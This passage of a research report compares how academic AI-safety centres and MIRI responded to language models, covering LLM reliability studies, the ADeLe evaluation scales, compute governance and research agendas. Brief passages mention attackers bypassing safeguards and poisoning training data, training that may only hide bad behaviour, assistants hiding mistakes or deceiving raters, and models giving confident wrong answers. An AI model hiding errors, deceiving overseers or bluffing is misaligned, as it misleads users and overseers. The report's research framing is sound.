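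Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers, as expected, but they also gave more wrong ones because they left fewer questions unanswered. In an invented example, an early model answers 30 questions out of 100 correctly and 20 wrongly, and produces nothing usable for the other 50. A later model answers 60 correctly and 38 wrongly, and declines two. The later model gives twice as many correct answers, but also almost twice as many wrong ones. Among the questions each model fails to answer correctly, the share that get a plausible but wrong answer rises from 29% to 95%. The researchers found the same pattern in all three model families, most clearly in GPT.

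Models failed more often as questions got harder, but they also failed on some very easy ones, so users couldn't avoid errors by asking only easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest ones. The models also didn't decline to answer more often as difficulty rose. There was almost no range of questions where a user could safely assume that a model would either be right or admit that it didn't know. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions of up to medium difficulty.

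In a second survey, people judged whether a model's answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as difficult. Their judgements were reliable only on easy sums and on many of the anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing letters.

The title of Zhou and colleagues' paper, "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable", makes the change sound worse than it was. When the early models failed to answer, much of what they produced was useless, irrelevant text. Post-training removed that text but seldom taught the models to say "I don't know" instead. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers had penalised hedged answers, and suggest training models to decline at the right times. Post-trained models were also less sensitive to how people worded a question, which is an improvement in reliability. The results resemble those from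 TruthfulQA, where small models avoided many false statements by being uninformative.

The study also left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, which have since become standard. Two medical studies from 2026 give some idea of how the problem has changed. In July, *Beyond accuracy* reported on twelve models used to automate assessment work, each run three times. Most were highly accurate whenever they finished the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed completely on another, so someone who tested them only once could easily have chosen one of these. In September, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with the errors concentrated in probability problems and in areas where the science was still changing. Such errors are easier to anticipate than the scattered ones of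 2023. However, on the hardest questions different models chose the same wrong answers, so asking a second model is a weak check.

### Rating what a question demands

If users can't tell from a question's apparent difficulty whether a model will get it right, they need a better description of the question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed one. *Nature* published the final version under the same title on 1 April 2026. Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist who had worked on Animal-AI from the start, was a coauthor.

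The method, called ADeLe, rates a question on 18 scales. Eleven measure demands on general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five measure demands on knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes, because a model may have memorized a familiar question or may make a mistake in a long list of simple sums. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

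Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. This is meant to make level 4 in chemistry comparable to level 4 in social understanding. But the researchers haven't yet calibrated the scales against real populations, so such comparisons are only approximate.

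Written instructions describe every level of every scale, with three sample questions for each level. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people checked its work by rating 900 of the questions, three people to a question, and discussed ratings that differed by two levels or more. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 normally counts as good. But all five helped write the paper, so the check doesn't test whether outsiders would read the instructions the same way.

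The researchers then measure a model's ability on each scale. They take the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit a curve that falls as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

One of their examples shows why this is more stable than a score. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, answered 62% of about 3,800 questions correctly on the scale for natural science, and its ability was 4.3. If someone made the test harder by adding 500 copies of the 699 questions at level 5, the score would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability would stay the same.

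The calculation also uses only the results of the model being evaluated. Older statistical methods from psychology estimate abilities from a whole group's results on the same test. That works fairly well for schoolchildren, because each year's group is much like the last. The group of AI models changes every few months, which changes the estimates for old models too.

### One prediction by hand

In the 2026 paper, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, has ability levels of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0, in the same order. Questions from the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, require about 4 and sometimes 5.

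A simple curve for the chance of meeting one demand d with ability a is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where k sets how steeply success falls. When d equals a, the chance is one half, which matches the definition of ability. The table uses k = 1.5 and multiplies the three chances together, as if the model had to meet each demand separately.

| Kind of reasoning | Model's ability | School question | Chance | Competition question | Chance |
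|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 4.5 | 2 | 98% | 5 | 32% |
| Logical | 4.3 | 1 | 99% | 4 | 61% |
| Inductive | 4.2 | 0 | almost 100% | 4 | 57% |
| All three | | | 97% | | 11% |

The model actually answered 90.5% of GSM8K questions and 13.3% of the harder OlymMATH questions correctly. The OlymMATH prediction came close partly by luck, since 1.5 is an arbitrary choice and the demands aren't independent. But the calculation shows how a moderate rise in difficulty can turn near-certain success into probable failure for the same model. If the model's quantitative ability were only 1, the same calculation would put its chance on the school question at about 18%.

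This also explains some of the disagreement about whether language models can reason. A researcher would conclude that this model reasons well if they tested it on GSM8K, but hardly at all if they used the harder OlymMATH questions.

### How well the predictions hold up

In the study, a program learned to predict each model's success on a question from that question's 19 numbers. The researchers compared it with two programs that used the question's text instead. One used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a small language model trained for the purpose.

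A predictor's score is the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These scores are averages for 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | From the 19 numbers | From word summaries | From a trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
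| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 numbers did no better than the trained language model. Once the questions had ratings, however, training took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model. The 19 numbers did better on new material, where the other programs had learned clues that no longer applied.

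A score of 0.75 still leaves many mistakes, and the predictions were worse on unfamiliar tasks, where users most need them. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers blame a shortage of very hard questions, because the method can't learn where a model fails if it sees few failures. Models have since become much stronger, so the scales need levels above 5, which the researchers plan to add.

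Microsoft, whose researchers co-wrote the study, reports in its post *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The paper gives 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on familiar tasks, using the score in the table, so Microsoft is probably loosely describing this score as accuracy. An ordinary accuracy of 88% would be less impressive than it sounds, since always predicting success for GPT-4o would be correct 71% of the time.

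The ratings may be more useful for judging tests than for predicting answers. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks covered a good range of difficulty in what it claimed to measure and required little else. None met both conditions. A test of medical calculation, for instance, mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long patient record. The ratings also showed that knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at questions about people's minds. The second result is based on only about 300 questions.

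None of this measures whether a model will behave well. A model with strong social understanding could use it to comfort or manipulate someone. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) examines propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It uses ADeLe's ratings of a request to estimate, before the model replies, the risk that the reply will be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues hope others will write scales for values and safety, which would bring this research much closer to alignment.

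Several institutions claim credit for the study. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes it as led by Cambridge. Microsoft's post credits its own researchers, along with Princeton and Valencia, but not Cambridge. The method's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, names the centre, Microsoft and Princeton as its founders. The author list supports sharing the credit. The centre had the idea and some of the people before 2020, but needed partners to carry it out on this scale.

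### Governing AI through its chips

CSER's best-known recent work on AI is a February 2024 report on computing hardware. According to the University of Cambridge, it had nineteen authors, and CSER led it jointly with OpenAI, GovAI, the Leverhulme centre and another Cambridge institute.

In a summary on CSER's website, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *What role can “compute” play in AI governance?*, argue that computing power, or "compute", is an unusually good point at which to regulate the most advanced AI. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those in seconds and hide them on a small drive. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains the three properties that make chips different:

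- They are detectable. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and nobody can buy or run that many without attracting notice.
- They are excludable. A chip is a physical object, so a government can stop someone from getting it, or a cloud company can refuse to rent it out.
- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure what they do.

Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. According to a version of the argument written for Lawfare, a website on national security law, this concentration also makes chips easier to detect and to withhold.

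The third property lets governments write rules with numbers in them. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model would face extra duties. The reporting rule in the 2023 American executive order would not have covered it, because that rule started at 10²⁶ operations. The next president revoked the order in January 2025.

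Governments could use this power in three ways. They could track chips to learn who is building what. They could decide who gets them, for example by subsidising university researchers or limiting exports. And they could enforce rules directly, perhaps with chips that can't be used for unlicensed training runs.

The most serious objection is that the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger and is becoming less reliable. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below the European threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models. Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which a threshold for training does not take into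 account.

Control over chips also does little once a model has leaked or been published, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The supply chain may also become less concentrated, since a country that can't buy the best chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. The control may therefore weaken the more governments use it.

A government that can see every large computation and switch some of them off would also gain a great deal of power over its companies and critics, which it could abuse. Because OpenAI took part in the report, readers may suspect that large developers would welcome rules that hold back their rivals, although thresholds of this kind burden large developers most.

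In its summary, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence presents computing power as a way to choose which systems deserve closer tests before release. A rough filter is enough for that if regulators keep adjusting it and look at a model's abilities afterwards. Banning a model because of its training computation alone would be much harder to justify.

The report is about language models only indirectly, since its proposal would apply equally to any system that took as much computing to train. But the proposal became practical because language models made AI development depend on enormous, visible data centres. A similar rule would have been much less effective in 2016, when AI development depended less on such facilities.

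### CSER's other risks and its new institute

AI remains one of several subjects at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre lists more than thirty workshops among its achievements, on subjects including the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives (engineered genes that spread through wild populations). It also helped organise workshops on climate change at the Vatican, which it believes influenced a papal encyclical. Its projects include a self-guided walk around Cambridge for the public.

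In 2023 CSER became part of the new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Leverhulme centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which looks for ways to combine human and machine intelligence. The institute runs master's and doctoral programmes, and CSER began its own master's degree in 2025. A degree trains people for many kinds of work on risk. It also commits a centre to subjects it can teach for years, which makes a sudden change of subject less likely.

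Language models probably account for a small part of CSER's work. The University of Cambridge's news page about the centre has four items, two of which concern AI policy. One covers the hardware report, and the other covers earlier proposals for making AI more trustworthy, such as rewarding people who find biased algorithms. Neither is a study of how language models behave. The institute's homepage listed six news items between April and July 2026. One was about Leverhulme centre members on a European Union scientific panel, and none mentioned CSER in its headline. News pages are a crude measure because press offices choose what they find interesting, but these pages are consistent with CSER's description of itself, which still gives AI equal standing with biological and environmental risks.

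This report classifies CSER as having held course because it advised governments on AI before 2020 and continued to do so as the technology changed.

### A group that began with the new systems

David Krueger started a research group in Cambridge's engineering department in 2021, the year after GPT-3. He was also a research affiliate of CSER (University of Cambridge, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, 2023), so for a time the centre had a link to the kind of technical research it didn't do itself. His group belonged to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab. His page there lists among his interests the alignment of foundation models, which are large models, including language models, that developers adapt to many tasks.

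The group had little computing hardware. A grant notice titled *David Krueger* records a $200,000 grant for computing in February 2021. The funder noted that the group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them the best available. A company training a large model at that time would have used thousands of GPUs.

The group's most ambitious publication, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), required no AI chips. It set out 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions. Usman Anwar and Krueger, its first and last authors, were both at Cambridge. The other 40 authors came from more than twenty institutions and included Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Markus Anderljung of GovAI.

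The agenda begins by distinguishing alignment from safety. A model is aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. A model can have one property without the other. For example, a model built to write convincing scam emails may be aligned with a criminal developer, and a medical assistant that is trying to help may still be unsafe because it makes mistakes.

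Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding. Researchers don't know, for instance, how a model learns a new task from a few examples in its input, how its abilities change with size, or whether several models that are safe alone will be safe together. They also lack a rigorous idea of what a model's "capability" is, which the general scales later tried to provide.

Another six concern methods for building and checking models. Pretraining teaches models undesirable behaviour, and later training may only hide it. Attackers can get round a model's safeguards or plant harmful examples in its training data. Tools for looking inside a network often give misleading explanations, and tests can overestimate a model's ability if it has already seen the questions.

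The last five are about society: whose values a model should follow, deliberate misuse, untrustworthy systems, economic disruption and weak governance. Under governance, Anwar and colleagues list as an open problem that controls on computing power may not be robust. Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the hardware report earlier that year, were among the coauthors who raised this doubt.

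Anwar and colleagues chose problems already visible in existing models and left out more speculative ones. They meant each question to be about the size of a doctoral thesis. Ten students, each finishing a thesis every four years, would need 80 years to work through 200 questions. The agenda was therefore meant more for the whole field than for one group in Cambridge.

It also came near the end of the group's time at Cambridge. Krueger had spent part of 2023 as a research director on the founding team of what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, and in 2024 he left for the University of Montreal. Mila, the Quebec AI institute he joined, lists him as still affiliated with CSER and the Berkeley centre. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that gave him a chair in 2025, says in its profile *David Krueger* that his research focuses on the risks of advanced AI, especially agents and language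 models. Also in 2025, he founded Evitable, a non-profit that tries to inform and organise the public about the dangers of AI.

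## Why the groups responded differently

Three of the five centres were still open in late 2026. The table describes each one and what it did. "Control over hiring" means whether a centre could fill a post once it had the money.

| Centre | Host | Agenda around 2019 | Control over hiring | Main response | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley's computer science department | Technical theory | Fairly free | Extension, plus separate language-model research | Open |
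| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Philosophy, AI safety and governance | Frozen from 2020 | Dispersal | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Philosophy and economics | Unclear | A turn towards AI in general | Closed July 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | Policy on several risks | No known freeze | Held course | Open |
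| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | Mixed, including tests of AI | No known freeze | Extension | Open |

None of the five centres moved both its agenda and most of its new work to language models. Six explanations might account for how far each moved and in what direction.

### How easily the agenda transfers

Groups whose questions apply to language models with little change would likely start studying these models early, while groups whose work never depended on how AI systems are built have little reason to change.

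The Leverhulme researchers at Cambridge could carry their methods over from simulated animals to chatbots because a psychologist's test needs only something that responds to it. The advice on chips from CSER, the other Cambridge centre, would be much the same for any AI system that took a lot of computing to train.

Berkeley also had an idea that transferred easily, social choice theory, although the group was known for a different one. The theory covers how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and RLHF has to do this with its raters' preferences. If 60% of raters slightly prefer blunt answers and 40% strongly prefer gentle ones, an ordinary reward model learns to favour blunt answers, because raters only pick the answer they prefer and can't show how strongly they prefer it. A conference paper by Rachel Freedman, Wes Holliday and others, which CHAI lists among its publications,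 proposes using social choice theory to deal with such disagreements.

The ease of applying existing methods to language models can't explain the delay at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). A philosopher can write about chatbots without a laboratory, yet GPI's philosophy papers on AI risk all date from 2023 or later. The eight psychology papers it lists under AI and digital minds are all from 2024 or 2025.

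In 2019 assistance games would have looked like a natural fit for language models, since a chatbot has to work out what a person wants. The difficulties with planning and with modelling the human took years to become clear.

### Control over hiring and money

A centre that can recruit can move to a new subject by hiring people who already know it, while one that cannot has to retrain its existing staff or lose them.

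FHI had money but couldn't use it, and by 2022 it couldn't update its website. Sandberg writes that even before the freeze, it was nearly impossible to hire a senior researcher whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic background. Those restrictions would have excluded many of the engineers an institute needs to run experiments on language models.

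Donations paid for growth at CHAI in Berkeley. In the year covered by Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023), the centre added three postdoctoral researchers, four affiliated faculty and two graduate students. It kept provably beneficial AI as its aim, so its freedom to hire did not determine its research aim.

Evidence from Cambridge supports the same conclusion. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page lists Lucius Caviola, a former GPI researcher, as an assistant professor in social science at the Leverhulme centre. Much of his recent work is on how people would respond to AI systems that might have feelings. The centre could evidently recruit someone to work on AI, and it chose a social scientist. CSER also had no known hiring freeze, and it kept its existing research direction.

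Control over hiring is a much better explanation for why FHI shrank than for what the other centres studied. Even in Oxford the explanation is incomplete, because GPI belonged to the same faculty and turned towards AI while FHI was closing.

### Turnover of students and short-contract staff

Students choose a topic when they arrive, so a centre with many students might change topic even if its director doesn't. Suppose a centre has 20 doctoral students who each stay five years and keep the topic they started with. Four leave and four arrive every autumn. If every newcomer from 2020 onwards chose language models, 12 of the 20 would be working on them by autumn 2022.

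Judging by its publications up to 2023, Berkeley changed more slowly than that. Students and other junior researchers led much of the work that followed, and one of them, Dan Hendrycks, had started in 2020. But some of the change came from existing researchers switching topics rather than new ones replacing them. Micah Carroll, for example, moved from recommender systems to chatbots.

FHI is the clearest evidence that turnover alone was not enough to move a group to language models. Its contracts lasted two or three years, so its staff should have changed faster than Berkeley's students, but few of its researchers took up language models. Departures bring in new interests only if the group hires replacements. Existing researchers could also change subject. At the Leverhulme centre, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke worked on the animal tests and then helped write the research on language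 models.

### Computing power and access to models

Language-model research can require expensive hardware, which universities often lack. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the GPUs (graphics chips) they could use for experiments. A typical respondent could use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, according to a summary in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The survey reached people through word of mouth, Twitter and university chat channels, so the respondents may not be typical of academics in general.

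The size of model that a group can run or train on four GPUs depends on how much memory the GPUs have. At the time of the survey, a popular desktop card with 24 gigabytes of memory cost $1,300, and a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes cost $19,000. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits on the desktop card. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 350 gigabytes, slightly more than the 320 gigabytes on four data-centre cards. Training a model usually takes about eight times as much memory as storing it, or 128 gigabytes for the smaller model, unless researchers adjust only a small part of the network.

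The groups' research fits the computing resources they had. The Berkeley studies of manipulation and empowerment trained models with 8 billion parameters. Evans and his colleagues at FHI relied on OpenAI for access to GPT-3. David Krueger's poorly equipped group in Cambridge wrote a research agenda that needed no chips.

Universities have several ways round the shortage. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists shared university clusters, cloud credits, paid access to companies' models and joint projects with companies. Each has drawbacks. Shared clusters often have long queues, and researchers can't always publish what they do on a company's machines. Paid access usually lets researchers send questions to a model but not examine its internal activity. That is enough for a test like TruthfulQA,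 but not for the Berkeley method of reducing sycophancy, which uses the reward model's internal activity.

Several studies suggest that the shortage of computing matters less than people assume. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations, but the study found no strong link between computing and whether the researchers worked in universities or companies. In *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents worried more about finding talented people and data than about computing, with few differences between academia and industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied leading conferences on language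 processing and reached the conclusion in its title.

A shortage of computing power can't explain why the five centres responded differently, because they all faced it. CSER and GPI hardly needed GPUs for their work. The shortage does clearly limit who can build the most capable systems. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none that came from a university. Counts of published papers probably understate the shortage's effect on research, because they miss anyone who gave up on a topic for lack of chips.

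### What the leaders believed

Directors have more reason to move to language models early if they expect the models to become general AI than if they consider them a dead end. Russell comes closest to considering them a dead end. When Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley asked him what he would be watching in 2026, he wrote that the performance of language models "seems to have plateaued" and that there were clear theoretical limits on how efficiently they could learn simple concepts. He listed these among the reasons many people expected an AI bubble to burst. But the models improved rapidly during 2026.

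Russell also thought that if the bubble didn't burst, AI would come close to general intelligence, and that nobody had a convincing plan for controlling it. In 2023 he was worried enough about stronger language models to call for a pause. He could expect AI to become very powerful and still refuse to build on language models, because nobody can prove anything about how they work. That objection explains Berkeley's agenda better than doubts about what the models can do.

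His colleagues weren't bound by his views, as the range of subjects at CHAI's June 2026 workshop suggests. *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited posters on fifteen subjects for the event, which was planned for about 250 people. Provably beneficial AI was listed first and "LLM safety and guardrails" second. Assistance games shared an entry with human–AI collaboration, and the list also included formal verification, interpretability and AI ethics.

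This explanation doesn't fit FHI well. Bostrom had for decades expected very powerful AI, yet the institute never made language models its main focus. Beliefs can also result from a research agenda instead of causing it. Someone who has spent years on provable systems is more likely to notice evidence that unprovable ones fail.

### The pull of companies and new organisations

AI companies can offer higher pay and access to the best models, and government institutes and non-profits can offer direct influence. If these attractions matter most, technical researchers would likely be the first to leave academia, and they would continue their work on language models elsewhere.

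The departures of Berkeley's recent graduates and of Krueger fit that prediction. But Berkeley's language-model research grew while its graduates were leaving for companies and non-profits. Outside jobs may even have encouraged that research, since a student who wants to work at an AI company has a good reason to learn about its main product.

The appeal of a new job is hard to separate from the frustrations of the old one. FHI's governance team left in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI policy popular, partly to escape the faculty's restrictions. Some dispersal was also intentional. Sandberg describes FHI's usual approach as taking up a neglected subject, showing that progress was possible, and letting others take over once the field was established. An institute that works this way would lose people and subjects even if its university treated it well. It would normally replace them, but the hiring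 freeze made that much harder.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is a similar group outside a university. It spent most of its history on technical research into how to build superhuman AI safely. According to MIRI (2024), it began to reduce that research in late 2020 and turned to public communication and governance in 2023. This was not a pivot in this report's sense, although MIRI calls it one, because most of the new work is not about language models.

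MIRI's chief executive explains its response in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that a research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, which made them more pessimistic about how much time was left. At the same time, politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Its leaders therefore lost hope in technical research and gained some hope in governments. A dissenting note published with the update argued that MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and should do more technical work to support regulation.

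MIRI had no faculty who could stop it from replacing its technical staff with writers and policy researchers. It also expected to end 2024 with $16 million in savings, enough for about two years, so it could change direction before finding out whether donors approved. MIRI (2025) reports a communications team of about seven, a bestselling book on the dangers of superintelligence, a draft international agreement to halt its development, and only a small amount of technical alignment research. In 2026, its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

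MIRI sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years, but raised only $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI. Being independent of a university let it change quickly, but it also had to rely on donors who might not fund the new work.

The comparison suggests that leaders' beliefs mattered. MIRI had the freedom that FHI lacked, and could have hired people to study language models. It didn't, because its leaders thought such research would come too late. Russell also asked governments to step in, but he still thought making AI safe was a technical problem worth working on, and his centre kept doing research.

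### Whether Berkeley was right to keep assistance games

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell justified persistence from stubbornness. He thought one failed prediction was a poor reason to abandon a theory, and judged whole research programmes instead. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members won't give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. It is progressive if such changes lead its members to predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

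Astronomy provides an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, but that planet doesn't exist.

The hard core of assistance games is that a machine should serve a human's goal, be uncertain what the goal is, and learn about it from what the human does. Researchers can change the other assumptions, for instance that the human is rational or sees everything the machine does. The core is advice about how to build machines, so it isn't true or false in the way a prediction is. Lakatos's test applies only to what the theory implies about how machines will behave after different kinds of training.

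The argument for persisting is that some of these predictions have come true. In theory, an assistant that shares a hidden goal with a human should treat a correction as evidence about the rest of the goal. AssistanceZero did this in the building game without being programmed to. The group's tests with different simulated humans also confirmed that wrong models of people can cause problems, as the theory predicted.

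Changing an assumption also led to a new prediction. When Lang and colleagues dropped the assumption that raters see everything, they derived overjustification, in which an assistant wastes effort reassuring suspicious raters, as well as the more familiar fault of hiding mistakes. An experiment could show the prediction about overjustification to be wrong.

Carroll's research on recommender systems was also an early warning of the kind of problem that later appeared in GPT-4o. But anyone worried about badly chosen rewards could have made the same forecast without the theory of assistance games, so the theory deserves only some of the credit.

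Critics can point out that the programme's founders didn't foresee how much machines would learn about people from predicting text, and that companies built useful assistants with the cruder method. Supporters could afterwards describe what the machines learned as a good starting distribution over the reward parameters θ, but this is the sort of adjustment Lakatos distrusted. Since θ can encode almost anything, it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against the programme's core.

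The growing list of exceptions to the off-switch theorem is another, weaker sign of the programme's decline. Researchers derived these exceptions from the mathematics before any machine had contradicted the theory by disobeying, so they were finding the theory's limits rather than explaining away its failures.

On this evidence, assistance games have produced useful warnings about training on human feedback, but they remain unproven as a way to build assistants outside simple settings. The most important test is whether the method Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for language models beats RLHF at getting models to ask clarifying questions and avoid deception. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to train two copies of the same language model with equal computing power, one by each method, and give both to real users. Someone who didn't know which model had produced the finished work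 would then check it for false claims of success.

Lakatos set no deadline for such a test. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this made the standard useless for deciding when to give up, because a degenerating programme can always recover later. The first paper on assistance games appeared ten years ago, and the proposal for language models dates only from 2025.

The decision also depends on what other groups are doing. Suppose a twentieth group working on RLHF would raise the chance of making it safe from 60% to 61%, while the first group working on assistance games would raise their chance of success from zero to 5%. If the two successes would be equally valuable, and each would still help if the other method failed, the new group should choose assistance games, even though they are much less likely to work. Large companies were already putting far more effort into RLHF than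 a university could.

Continuing with assistance games also took fairly little of the Berkeley centre's effort. Judging by Shallow Review, few people worked on them, and several others at the centre were studying language models at the same time. Ignoring language models across the whole centre would have been a much more serious mistake. Berkeley was slow to start on language models, as its publications before late 2023 show, but keeping a few people on assistance games doesn't explain that. Most of Russell's other papers in those years were about neither assistance games nor language models.

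### How much five cases can show

With six explanations and five centres, some explanation will fit almost any result. If each explanatory factor were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the five centres could show at most five of them. Several factors also occurred together. FHI had short contracts, a hiring freeze and staff with attractive offers elsewhere, so nobody can tell from its history alone how much each contributed.

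The cases aren't independent either. The two Oxford institutes shared a faculty and a major funder. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) reports that the new institute opened in November 2023. It has hosted both Cambridge centres since then and describes itself as a home for their existing work. The institute may have helped the centres survive, but it opened too late to explain their first responses to language models. MIRI isn't fully separate from the other groups, because its researchers wrote an early paper on correctable AI with Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

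A comparison within FHI avoids some of these problems. The governance team and the researchers who stayed at FHI had the same founder, city and university until 2021, when the governance team gained control over its hiring and FHI didn't. The governance team then grew, while FHI closed. This is better evidence that hiring mattered than any comparison between Oxford and Berkeley, although the governance team also chose to leave and worked on a subject that governments soon wanted help with.

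A useful study would follow individual researchers instead of centres. It would include everyone who began a doctorate or a first research job in AI safety between 2016 and 2019, at these centres and elsewhere, and record their topics, funding and access to models each year. These records could show whether people changed subject before or after they got access to a model, a new supervisor or a job offer. With a few hundred people, the study could also separate causes that occurred together at FHI.
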